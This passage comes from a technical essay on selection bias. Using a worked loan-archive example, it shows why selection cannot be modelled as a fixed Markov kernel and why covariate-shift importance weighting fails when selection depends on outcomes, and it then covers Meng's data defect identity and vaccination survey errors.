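Selection is non-Markovian in the sense that there is generally no single Markov kernel that reproduces a selection rule in every population, as a short proof shows. By contrast, the clerk's table is a single kernel that reproduces the clerk's mistakes for every lender. The definition has to cover every population because, for any one pair of distributions P and P̃, some Markov kernel maps P to P̃.

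If a population contains only records of kind z, and these have some chance of surviving, selection may shrink the population, but every remaining record is still of kind z, so the distribution does not change. A kernel that reproduces the selection must therefore send z to itself with certainty. If every kind of record has some chance of surviving, the kernel must do this for every kind, so it is the identity and leaves every population unchanged.

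Selection can change the proportions in a mixed population. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of record, 0 and 1, kept with probabilities s(0) = 1 and s(1) = 0.5. The surviving shares are 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, so selection turns (1/2, 1/2) into (2/3, 1/3). But selection leaves a population of only one kind unchanged, so a Markov kernel that agrees with it on both pure populations must be the identity. The identity would leave the mixed population at (1/2, 1/2), so no Markov kernel can agree with selection on both the pure populations and the mixed one.

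There are two exceptions. If every kind of record survives equally often, the identity is the right kernel. If only one kind can survive, a constant kernel is right, because every remaining record is of that kind. In all other cases the proof works, with a small addition when some kinds never survive. Suppose z never survives, while a and b do. Selection turns an equal mixture of z and a into all a, and an equal mixture of z and b into all b, so the kernel would have to send z always to a and also always to b, which is impossible.

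The cause is renormalization, the division by P(S=1). Multiplying P by s(x,y) is the same operation for every population, and it amounts to a kernel that loses mass. But P(S=1) is the average of s over the population, so the weight of a record depends on which other records were in the population with it. For the lender's 2,000 loans, P(S=1) is 0.59, and a repaid loan has a selection weight of 0.8/0.59, or 1.36. A lender with the same filing habits but only group A borrowers would keep 68% of its records, and a repaid loan would have a weight of 0.8/0.68, or 1.18.

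Pooling two populations also shows this. If the clerk misrecords A's loans and B's loans separately and then combines the books, the result is the same as if he had combined the books first and then misrecorded the loans, and each group still makes up half. Selection changes these proportions, so A makes up 57.6% of the loan archive.

We can make selection Markovian by leaving a placeholder for each lost record. The kernel keeps a record with probability s(x,y) and otherwise replaces it with a blank. Every column adds up to 1, the 2,000 loans become 1,180 records and 820 blanks, and the same table works for any lender. This kernel is not a Markovian corruption as Iacovissi and colleagues define it, because they require kernels to map the original set of inputs and outcomes back to itself. The earlier framework in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) lets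 the corrupted observations belong to a different set, and it covers semi-supervised learning, where some examples have no label. Under that broader definition, a bank that keeps every application form but lacks some outcomes has a Markovian corruption, even if the missing outcomes depend on default. The only step a single kernel cannot perform is discarding the blanks and recalculating the proportions.

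### Kernels that depend on the population

Researchers on particle methods use the selection formula deliberately and describe it with Markov kernels. These methods simulate a population of random points, called particles, and select among them at intervals. *An introduction to stochastic particle integration methods* (Del Moral, Peters and Vergé, 2012) describes particles with high scores as duplicating and those with low scores as dying. *On adaptive resampling strategies for sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2012) defines the operation as multiplying a distribution by a function and dividing by that function's average, which is the selection formula in different notation. The paper then rewrites it as a "nonlinear Markov transport equation", which is nonlinear because the kernel changes with the distribution it acts on.

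*On the Stability and the Approximation of Branching Distribution Flows* (2010) gives a formula for such kernels. In the notation used here, each record stays unchanged with probability ε/P(S=1), where ε is a number no larger than the smallest selection probability. Otherwise, a draw from the distribution proportional to (s − ε)P replaces it.

For the loan archive, let ε be 0.2. Each loan stays with probability 0.2/0.59, or 33.9%. The replacements are 61.5% repaid loans in A, 30.8% repaid loans in B and 7.7% defaults in B. None are defaults in A, so defaults in A fall from 10% of all loans to 3.4%, the share in P̃. Setting ε to 0 gives the constant kernel again. So many Markov kernels turn this P into this P̃, but each uses the population's distribution, and we would have to recalculate it for the next lender. They also don't describe what happened to the files, since no loan in the archive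 turned into another.

### Telling two populations apart

Whether a single kernel is fixed or adapts to the population has a measurable effect. Suppose someone draws a record from one of two populations, chosen by a fair coin toss, and we have to guess which population it came from. If the total variation distance between the populations (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities) is V, the best guesser is right with probability (1 + V)/2.

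The data processing inequality states that applying the same Markov kernel to both populations cannot increase this distance. This is because a guesser who has the original record could always run it through the kernel before guessing, so having only the processed record can't be an advantage. Van Rooyen and Williamson use the inequality to set limits on how well anyone can learn from corrupted data.

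Selection can increase the distance between two distributions. Suppose two lenders classify loans as repaid on time, repaid late or defaulted. The first lender's proportions are (0.98, 0.02, 0) and the second's are (0.98, 0, 0.02). The distance between them is 0.02, so the best guess at which lender a single record came from is right 51% of the time. If both lenders discard the loans that were repaid on time, the proportions in their archives become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The distance is then 1, and a single record identifies the lender with certainty. Discarding only 99% of the loans repaid on time would still raise the distance to 0.67.

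Selection makes the average surviving record more informative by removing uninformative ones, but it doesn't create information. Out of 100 original records, about two would reveal which lender they came from, and someone with all 100 could have picked out those two. If we keep the blanks and count them as observations, selection is a Markov kernel again and the inequality holds.

Physicists face the same problem when they discard failed trials, which they call postselection. *Postselected quantum hypothesis testing* (Regula, Lami and Wilde, 2022) studies an experimenter who must decide which of two quantum states a system is in, but may answer "inconclusive". Errors are counted only among the conclusive trials. In one version of the problem, a distance called the Hilbert projective metric gives the rate at which errors can shrink as trials accumulate. *Postselected communication over quantum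 channels* (2023) uses the fact that no positive linear map, including a kernel that loses mass, can increase this metric. The metric also doesn't depend on overall scale, so renormalization doesn't change it.

For two distributions over two outcomes, the Hilbert projective metric is the absolute value of the log odds ratio. This is why selection on the outcome alone leaves the odds ratio between groups A and B unchanged. In the loan archive, however, the ratio rose from 6 to 9 because the survival probabilities differ between the groups, so A and B did not go through the same map.

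### Loss correction

Many methods for learning from mislabeled data invert a kernel. Van Rooyen and Williamson call a kernel reconstructible if some matrix undoes it. They prove that for such a kernel we can compute a corrected loss whose average over the corrupted data equals the original loss's average over clean data, whatever the clean distribution P is.

For the clerk, the correction leaves the penalty unchanged on loans recorded as repaid. On loans recorded as defaulted, it charges 1.25 times the penalty for a true default minus 0.25 times the penalty for a true repayment. Suppose a model predicts default for everyone in group B, and each error carries a penalty of 1. Its true error rate is 40%. The clerk records 52% of the loans as repaid, with a penalty of 1 each, and 48% as defaulted, with a penalty of −0.25 each, so the average is 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40. In group A the same calculation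 gives 0.84 − 0.04 = 0.80, which also matches the true error rate. The correction requires knowing how often the clerk makes mistakes, but not how often borrowers default. Iacovissi and colleagues point out that negative penalties can cause problems when a program tries to minimize the loss.

No fixed corrected loss does this for selection, except in trivial cases. If a population contains only one kind of record, selection leaves it unchanged, so the corrected penalty for that kind must equal the original penalty. This holds for every kind of record, so the corrected loss must be the same as the original loss. But the original loss gives the wrong average on selected data, such as 18.6% instead of 40% for the model that predicts repayment for everyone.

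The constant kernel is one of the Markov kernels that link P to P̃, but no matrix can invert it, because it maps every population to the same distribution. Iacovissi and colleagues propose a different kind of inverse, the Bayesian inverse, which always exists in their setting. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a given corrupted record came from each possible clean one, which requires P as well as the kernel. Under the constant kernel, a record in the archive carries no information about which clean record it came from, so the Bayesian inverse replaces it with a fresh draw from P. The corrected loss for every record is then the model's average loss in the target population, which is the right answer but can't be computed without already knowing P.

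Weighting the records works better if we know the selection probabilities. We give each record a weight of 1/s(x,y), which is 1.25 for repaid loans, 5 for defaults in A and about 3.33 for defaults in B. The 220 defaults in the archive then have a total weight of 800, and all 1,180 records together have a weight of 2,000. If we divide 800 by the number of records, the estimated error rate of the model that predicts repayment for everyone is 0.68, which is the true 0.40 divided by P(S=1). Dividing by the total weight instead gives 0.40.

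So renormalization alone does little harm to learning. It multiplies every model's weighted loss by the same factor, so the best model stays the same, and dividing by the total weight removes the factor. Finding s(x,y) is the hard part. Iacovissi and colleagues treat this sort of correction, importance weighting, as a separate mechanism from inverting a kernel, and note that it also requires the training data to cover the cases that occur in the target population.

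### Selection on inputs alone

Being non-Markovian does not by itself explain why covariate-shift methods fail on selection bias, because they can correct some non-Markovian selection. Suppose that records survive with probability 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, whatever the outcome. A population of loans from A alone keeps its distribution, as does one from B alone, but an equal mixture of the two becomes 57.6% A and 42.4% B. The proof above applies unchanged, so this selection is non-Markovian in the same sense. It is also covariate shift, so giving the groups equal weight corrects the pooled default rate.

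In their table, Iacovissi and colleagues list covariate shift as Markovian and selection bias as non-Markovian, although this archive is an example of both. The two entries are compatible only if they describe different processes. A clerk could reach the same mix of groups by refiling about 15% of B's loans under A, and one fixed kernel would describe the refiling. But the refiled loans would still default at B's rate and would raise A's default rate to about 25%, so the result would not be covariate shift. To keep the default rates right, he would also have to redraw the outcome of each refiled loan at A's true rate, and the kernel would then depend on P.

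Markovian corruptions can defeat covariate-shift methods too. The clerk who records 20% of defaults as repaid applies a Markov kernel. His books have equal numbers of loans from A and B, as the population does, so a method that reweights by group would give every loan the same weight and leave the default rates at 16% and 48%. Such methods fail on both his books and the loan archive because P(y|x) has changed. In the archive, it changed because survival depends on the outcome within each group.

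## Why does reweighting by inputs fail?

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, reweights the training examples to match the target distribution. People who deploy a model usually know the inputs of the target population but not its outcomes, so in practice the weights depend on the inputs alone. Such weights can correct P̃(x), the mix of inputs in the dataset, but they can't change P̃(y|x), which non-ignorable selection distorts.

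### Where the assumption enters

Let ℓ(f(x),y) be the loss when a model predicts f(x) and the outcome is y. We want a low average loss in the target population, but we can only average over the training distribution. So we weight each training example by w(x) = P(x)/P̃(x). Summed over all inputs and outcomes, the weighted training loss is

Σ P̃(x,y) w(x) ℓ(f(x),y)

= Σ P̃(x) P̃(y|x) [P(x)/P̃(x)] ℓ(f(x),y)

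= Σ P(x) P̃(y|x) ℓ(f(x),y)

= Σ P(x) P(y|x) ℓ(f(x),y), **only if P̃(y|x) = P(y|x)**

The last line is the target loss. The steps before it are algebra, and they hold for any training distribution that covers the target's inputs. The covariate-shift assumption is needed only for the last step, which replaces the training distribution of outcomes given inputs with the target's. Kimura and Hino make this replacement without comment in the final line of their derivation. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, explicitly assume that a single distribution of outcomes given inputs governs both training and test data.

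If the assumption is false, the derivation stops at the third line. The weighted loss is then the average loss in a hybrid population with the target's inputs and the dataset's outcomes.

Even when the covariate-shift assumption is true, the weights matter mostly for models too simple to represent P(y|x). *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) fits a straight line to points scattered around the curve y = −x + x³. No line can match the whole curve, and the weights make it fit best where the target population has most of its cases. A model flexible enough to represent P(y|x) doesn't need the weights if it has plenty of data. Under non-ignorable selection, that flexible model learns P̃(y|x) whether or not we weight by inputs.

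### The weight that would work

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive the correct weight from Bayes' rule:

P(x,y)/P̃(x,y) = P(S=1)/s(x,y)

The correct weight for each example is 1/α = P(S=1)/s(x,y), the inverse of the selection weight. P(S=1) is the same for every example, so only 1/s(x,y) matters for choosing a model. If selection depends only on the input, the weight becomes P(S=1)/P(S=1|x), which we can estimate by comparing the inputs in the dataset with those in the population. If selection also depends on the outcome, two examples with the same input but different outcomes can need different weights, and no function of the input alone can provide them.

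In the loan archive, 57.6% of the loans are from group A and 42.4% are from group B, while each group makes up half of the population. The input weights are therefore 0.5/0.576, or 0.868, for A and 0.5/0.424, or 1.18, for B.

| Record | Correct weight | Input weight |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, group A | 0.74 | 0.868 |
| Defaulted, group A | 2.95 | 0.868 |
| Repaid, group B | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Defaulted, group B | 1.97 | 1.18 |

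Each input weight is the average of the correct weights over the surviving records in that group. In group A, for example, 640 records should have a weight of 0.7375 and 40 should have a weight of 2.95, so the average over all 680 is 0.868. Weighting by inputs gives each group the right total but divides it wrongly between repaid and defaulted loans.

### Reweighting the loan archive

After weighting, each group counts for 590 of the 1,180 records. A's 40 defaults count as 34.7 and its 640 repaid loans as 555.3, so its default rate is still 5.9%. B's rate is still 36%. The overall rate rises from 18.6% to 20.9%, but the true rate is 40%.

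No other input weights could bring the estimate to 40% or change the default rates within the groups. A weight that depends only on the group multiplies that group's defaults and repaid loans by the same number, which cancels out of its default rate. The overall estimate is then a weighted average of 5.9% and 36%, so it can't exceed 36%.

Input weights can also make an estimate worse. Suppose instead that 20% of repaid and 10% of defaulted records had survived in group A, and 80% and 50% in group B. The archive would hold 160 repaid loans and 20 defaults from A, and 320 repaid loans and 300 defaults from B. Its pooled default rate would be 320 in 800, which is the true 40%, because the surplus of B's loans happens to offset the missing defaults. Reweighting the groups to equal size would remove the surplus but not replace the missing defaults, so the estimate would fall to 29.7%.

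Selection can distort default rates even when the input weights are near 1. Suppose group B had kept 95% of its repaid records and 50% of its defaults, while group A's records stayed as they were in the original archive. Each group would have 680 surviving records, so the input weights would all be exactly 1, yet the default rates would be 5.9% in A and 44.1% in B. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which studies how well estimated effects carry over from one population to another, finds that differences in observed covariates are not enough to explain the shifts. It proposes using the size of the covariate shift to predict the size of the shift in outcomes given covariates. That may work where the two shifts tend to grow together, but the selection formula doesn't require them to.

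Weighting by outcome does better on the loan archive, but it requires the overall default rate, which the archive lacks. If that rate is known to be 40%, a label-shift correction weights every default by 0.4/0.186, or about 2.15, and every repaid loan by 0.6/0.814, or about 0.74. The corrected default rates are 15.4% in A and 62.1% in B, compared with true rates of 20% and 60%. (The label-shift rates of 12.5% and 56.3% given earlier were calculated from the group shares instead of the overall default rate.) Repaid loans get exactly the right weight because they survived equally often in both groups. Defaults should be weighted 2.95 in A and 1.97 in B, so a weight of 2.15 corrects too little in A and slightly too much in B.

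### How people estimate the weights

Much of the literature estimates the ratio P(x)/P̃(x) directly rather than estimating both distributions and dividing, because, as Huang and colleagues warn, a small error in the denominator can produce a very large weight.

One approach trains a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. Bickel and colleagues show that the weight is

w(x) = [P(train)/P(target)] × [1/P(train|x) − 1]

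where P(train|x) is the probability that an input x from the pooled data came from the training set. Suppose we pool the 1,180 archive records with a list of the groups of 2,000 borrowers, half of them in each group. Of the 1,680 entries for group A, 680 came from the archive, so P(train|A) is 0.405 and the second bracket is 1.47. Multiplying by 1,180/2,000 gives 0.868. The classifier recovers the input weight exactly and has no way to find the correct one, since the borrower list doesn't include outcomes.

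Huang and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching, which finds the weights without a classifier. A kernel measures similarity between inputs and corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features. The method chooses weights to bring the features' weighted averages over the training inputs as close as possible to their averages over the target inputs. It keeps each weight between zero and a cap, and the average weight close to 1. With a sufficiently rich kernel, two distributions that agree on all these feature averages must be identical, so with unlimited data the weights equal P(x)/P̃(x). In the loan archive, the only feature to match is the group, and matching its average gives the weights 0.868 and 1.18 again.

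Recent work on training neural networks still uses the method, solving the matching problem again for every small batch of examples. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this slow step with a few quick updates. It targets joint shifts in inputs and outcomes, for which input data alone are not enough. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift and first compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions, where the ratio is easier to estimate. It had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. For the loan archive, a better estimator could only reproduce 0.868 and 1.18, which we already know exactly.

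### What the error bounds guarantee

Cortes and colleagues asked how much harm errors in the estimated weights can do. They call a learning algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the trained model's loss on any example. They prove that a large family of regularized kernel methods, which penalize complicated models, is stable in this sense. Suppose we estimate the selection probability at each input by counting what share of the population's cases entered the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the target losses of the model trained with these estimates and the one trained with perfect weights is then at most

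C · B² · √[(log 2m′ + log(1/δ)) / (p₀n)]

Here n is the number of unlabeled cases from the population, m′ is the number of distinct inputs in the training data, and p₀ is the probability of the rarest input, so p₀n is roughly how often that input appears among the unlabeled cases. B is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated, and C depends on the loss, the kernel and the regularization strength. The bound shrinks as n grows. A second bound, for kernel mean matching, also shrinks with more data and grows with the largest weight.

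These results are useful, but "perfect" in them means weighting by 1/P(S=1|x). Cortes and colleagues turn to that weight after assuming that selection is independent of the labels. The bounds compare two sets of input weights, and they still hold if the assumption is false, but the estimated weights then converge on the wrong input weights. In the loan archive, the counts give the exact values of P(S=1|x), 0.68 and 0.50, yet the default rates are still 5.9% and 36%.

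Their experiments show that estimating the weights can go wrong even when selection does depend only on inputs. On nine regression datasets, they selected examples with a probability that depended on a random combination of the features. They tried ten combinations per dataset and kept the one where perfect weights helped most. Weights estimated by counting examples within clusters of similar ones beat no weighting on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching did worse than no weighting on four. On data about California housing, for example, kernel mean matching had a normalized squared error of 0.595, against 0.395 without weights and 0.360 with perfect weights.

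### Why it sometimes helped under selection on labels

Huang and colleagues open with an example of breast cancer screening. They point out that the sample has too few diseased cases, which biases P(y|x). A page later they assume that P(y|x) is unchanged, because the problem is otherwise unsolvable. They then test their method on data that violate this assumption, and the method often does well.

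One test of kernel mean matching used 699 breast cancer cases with nine features, keeping benign cases with probability 0.1 and malignant ones with probability 0.9. Over 30 random splits, the method had a lower average test error than no weighting. With large training sets, it even beat weighting by the true inverse selection probabilities. Selection also depended on the outcome in seven other datasets.

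| Dataset | Measure | No weights | True inverse selection probabilities | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | Squared error | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| California housing | Squared error | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Delta Ailerons | Squared error | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.401 |
| Ailerons | Squared error | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Haberman | Test error | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten 6 vs 8 | Test error | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
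| Handwritten 3 vs 9 | Test error | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The squared errors are divided by the variance of the outcome. Kernel mean matching did better than no weighting in all seven, though for the handwritten digits the difference was small compared with the variation between trials.

The most likely explanation for the classification results is that the inputs nearly determined the outcome. If x determines y, selecting on y is the same as selecting on x, and the result is covariate shift. The breast cancer data come close to this, since the unweighted classifier misclassified only 5% of cases in a run where selection depended on the features. Huang and colleagues also found that their weights were proportional to the inverse of the true selection probabilities, high for benign cases and low for malignant ones. The method never used the labels, but the features were enough to predict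 them.

Reweighting by inputs can remove most of the error when the input predicts the label well. Suppose there are 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant cases, and a lab test is positive for 98% of the malignant ones and 2% of the benign ones. Keeping 10% of benign and 90% of malignant cases leaves 100 benign and 900 malignant, so the malignant share rises from 50% to 90%. Half of the original cases test positive, and reweighting the remaining cases to match that proportion lowers the malignant share to 57.6%. In the loan archive, where the group predicts repayment much less well, input weights closed only about a tenth of the gap.

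Even here the probabilities are wrong. Of the 116 remaining cases that test negative, 18 are malignant, or 15.5%, when the true rate is 2%. This error wouldn't affect a classifier that only has to choose the likelier diagnosis, but it might affect a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

The regression results probably have more to do with simple models. Huang and colleagues used rather wide kernels, which produce smooth functions, and suggest that their method helps most with such functions. Selecting on the outcome also shifts the distribution of inputs, and a smooth function that fits poorly because it was fitted to the wrong region can improve a lot when the inputs are reweighted. These gains are real, but whether to expect them depends on how well the inputs predict the outcome in the target population, which can't be determined from a selected dataset.

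### Inputs that never enter the dataset

Importance weighting has three more problems, all of which can occur under pure covariate shift. The simplest is that the dataset may lack some inputs. If the lender had also served a group C and lost all of C's files, the weight for C would be P(C)/0. Reweighting A's and B's records cannot replace C's, so a model would have to extrapolate to make predictions for C. Bickel and colleagues therefore require every input with positive probability in the target population to have positive probability in the training distribution.

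Under selection on the outcome, that check is not enough. Suppose the archive had lost all of B's defaulted records. Group B would still appear in it, with 320 repaid loans, and its input weight would be finite and unremarkable. But the correct weight for B's defaults would be infinite, and every method that only reweights records would estimate a default rate of zero for B.

### Large weights

Inputs that are rare in the dataset but common in the population get large weights. If one record in a thousand survives, each survivor represents a thousand cases, and the estimate depends heavily on which few survive. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the loan archive, the correct weights of 1.25, 5 and 3.33 give 2,000²/4,500, or about 889, a modest loss from the actual 1,180 records.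 If A's defaults had survived with probability 0.005, we would expect a single surviving record with a weight of 200, and A's estimated default rate would depend almost entirely on whether zero, one or two defaults survived.

The usual remedies shrink the extreme weights, and Kimura and Hino describe two. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other replaces the ratio with P(x)/[(1 − λ)P̃(x) + λP(x)], which can never exceed 1/λ. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the second because ordinary ratios can diverge where the training density is small. Both remedies make the result more stable but add some bias, because they move it back toward the unweighted result. Theoretical work on the extreme cases has been slow to develop. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*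 (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

### Fading weights in large networks

Even correct weights can have little effect on a large neural network's final predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on the share of test images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, close to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point.

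This happens because such networks can fit every training example. Weights matter when fitting some examples better means fitting others worse, and that trade-off disappears when the model can fit them all. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss on separable data converges toward the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

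One of Byrd and Lipton's experiments is close to selection on the outcome. They removed some images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor, which is the correct adjustment. The removal shifted the network's predictions toward the larger class, and reweighting did not shift them back.

Later work disagrees about how general the problem is. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that it extends to methods that keep changing the weights during training, for both linear models and very wide networks. The paper also finds that regularization, which penalizes large parameters, helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) instead attributes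 the problem to the loss function. The cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the model grows more confident, and the paper proves that for linear classifiers, a loss that falls more slowly, at a polynomial rate, makes the final boundary depend on the weights. In experiments with neural networks, the polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. The two results are compatible, since Zhai and colleagues name new loss functions as a possible solution.

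Loss weights can also make a difference if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights reaches the same final solution. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reproduced the fading of the weights' effect during training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit all the training data. The weights can still matter in that case.

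A model whose only input is the borrower's group can't have this problem, because each group contains both repaid and defaulted loans, and no such model could fit them all. If the archive had enough detail to distinguish every borrower, a large network could memorize every outcome, and then even weights of 1/s(x,y) might lose their effect.

### Why validation does not reveal the failure

Developers normally check a model on examples they held back from training. Under covariate shift, they can weight the losses on these examples by P(x)/P̃(x) too, which is called importance-weighted cross-validation. Kimura and Hino show that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target loss. But the proof relies on the same step of replacing P̃(y|x) with P(y|x), and the held-out examples went through the same selection as the training examples.

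In the loan archive, weighted validation underestimates the error. It also selects the wrong model when choosing between a rule that predicts repayment for everybody and one that predicts repayment in A and default in B.

| Rule | Error on held-out archive records | Error after input weighting | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment for everybody | 18.6% | 20.9% | 40% |
| Repayment in A, default in B | 30.5% | 34.9% | 30% |

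The second rule is the best possible one, but it scores worse than the first under both kinds of validation. Input weighting even increases the first rule's apparent lead, from about 12 percentage points to 14.

Checking the predicted probabilities against held-out records doesn't help either. A model that predicts default rates of 5.9% for A and 36% for B will match those records almost perfectly, in each group and overall, with or without input weights.

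## How much error has selection caused in real datasets?

We need the right answer from another source to measure the error that selection causes. The clearest measurements come from surveys, where an official count or election result sometimes supplies that answer afterwards. Researchers can also remove records themselves, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, but then the size of the error depends on what they choose to remove.

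### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample mean as a product of three factors. For a population of N cases, of which n entered the dataset,

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ

ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between the selection indicator S and the outcome Y across the whole population. The square root grows with the share of the population that is missing, and σ is the standard deviation of Y.

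The identity follows from algebra and holds however the cases were selected, provided that the recorded outcomes are correct. The sample mean is the population average of S × Y divided by the selected share, n/N. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of S and Y, again divided by n/N. That covariance is the product of ρ and the standard deviations of S and Y. The standard deviation of S is √[(n/N)(1 − n/N)], and dividing it by n/N gives the square root in the formula.

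In the loan archive, the default rate is 18.6% instead of 40%, an error of −21.4 percentage points. The correlation between survival and default is −0.523, the square root of 820/1,180 is 0.834, and the standard deviation of default is 0.490. Their product is −0.214, or −21.4 percentage points.

The identity also tells us how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A random sample of m cases from a large population has a mean squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

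m ≈ n / [(N − n) ρ²]

For the loan archive, m is about 5, so a random sample of five of the original loans would estimate the overall default rate about as well as all 1,180 surviving records.

If the lender had made 20 million loans and lost records at the same rates, 11.8 million records would survive, and they would still be about as informative as a random sample of five loans. But the usual 95% margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would shrink from 2.2 percentage points to 0.02. Meng uses the term Big Data Paradox for this false confidence, which grows with the amount of data.

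Random sampling keeps ρ very small, typically about 1/√N. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ depends on their behavior and need not shrink as the population grows. If it stays the same, the error grows with the square root of the population, relative to that of a random sample of the same size. Meng used a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

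The identity holds for any average, including the default rate within one group or a model's average loss on test data. But like the odds identity, it can't correct anything without outside information, because S equals 1 for every case in the dataset.

### Vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled these counts from state and local offices and published them in 2021.

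| Survey | Average number of responses | How it recruited people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook newsfeed | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points too high |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC's figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 an estimate from a week of Delphi-Facebook data was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

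The correlation behind such an error can look negligible. Suppose half of the 255 million adults were vaccinated and a survey with 250,000 responses put the figure at 67%. Meng's identity gives a ρ of about 0.011. It is this small because only about one adult in a thousand responded, so S is almost always 0 and can't correlate strongly with vaccination status. Even if every respondent had been vaccinated, ρ would have been only 0.031. The odds identity gives a better sense of the scale, because it shows that vaccinated people were about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people.

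Weighting by recorded inputs did not remove the error. Delphi-Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, against 39% of adults. This group was also less likely to be vaccinated. Using the Household Pulse vaccination rates for each level of education, we estimate that this imbalance raised the Delphi-Facebook figure by about 3 points, at a time when it was 11 points too high. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate in late May was still more than 10 points too high.

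Bradley and colleagues also tried the reverse, reweighting one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as Delphi-Facebook did. The estimate became 1 point worse, but it was still only 2 points too high. The survey's accuracy came mostly from how it recruited people. For example, it gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. But two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined also missed the CDC's figure.

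Selection may not account for all of the 17 points. Some respondents may have misremembered or lied, and the identity includes any such error in ρ. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier draft of the study, objects that the data defect correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias, which Bradley and colleagues acknowledge. The surveys also asked different questions. The two large ones asked people whether they had received a vaccine, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have" among the possible answers. The CDC's count may be wrong too, but a 10% error in it would move the true rate by less than 10 points, too little to explain either large survey's result.

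*Big data, big problems* also argues that the correlation does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but these two surveys did exaggerate how fast vaccination was spreading, because their errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. This could happen even if people's willingness to respond never changed. If vaccinated people are always twice as likely to respond, a survey will report 9.5% when the true rate is 5% (an error of 4.5 points) and 66.7% when it is 50% (an error of 16.7 points).

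Similar comparisons in other countries found errors of about the same size or larger. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with the records of a government vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 points on average, and the smaller, with 2,700, by 14 points.

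*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German survey estimates of vaccination rates with official figures. Across 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59, the median error was 9.8 points. Most surveys from the first months of the campaign underestimated the rate and most later ones overestimated it, so subtracting the same number from every estimate wouldn't have corrected them all. The estimates had these errors even after weighting, which generally made them more accurate.

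### An election poll with matched inputs

Elections provide another check. The Cooperative Election Study interviewed 60,000 American adults before and after the 2024 presidential election. To choose them, it drew adults from a census survey and matched each one to the person in a pool of respondents who was most similar in characteristics such as gender and race. Like a covariate-shift correction, this matching aims to reproduce the population's mix of recorded inputs.

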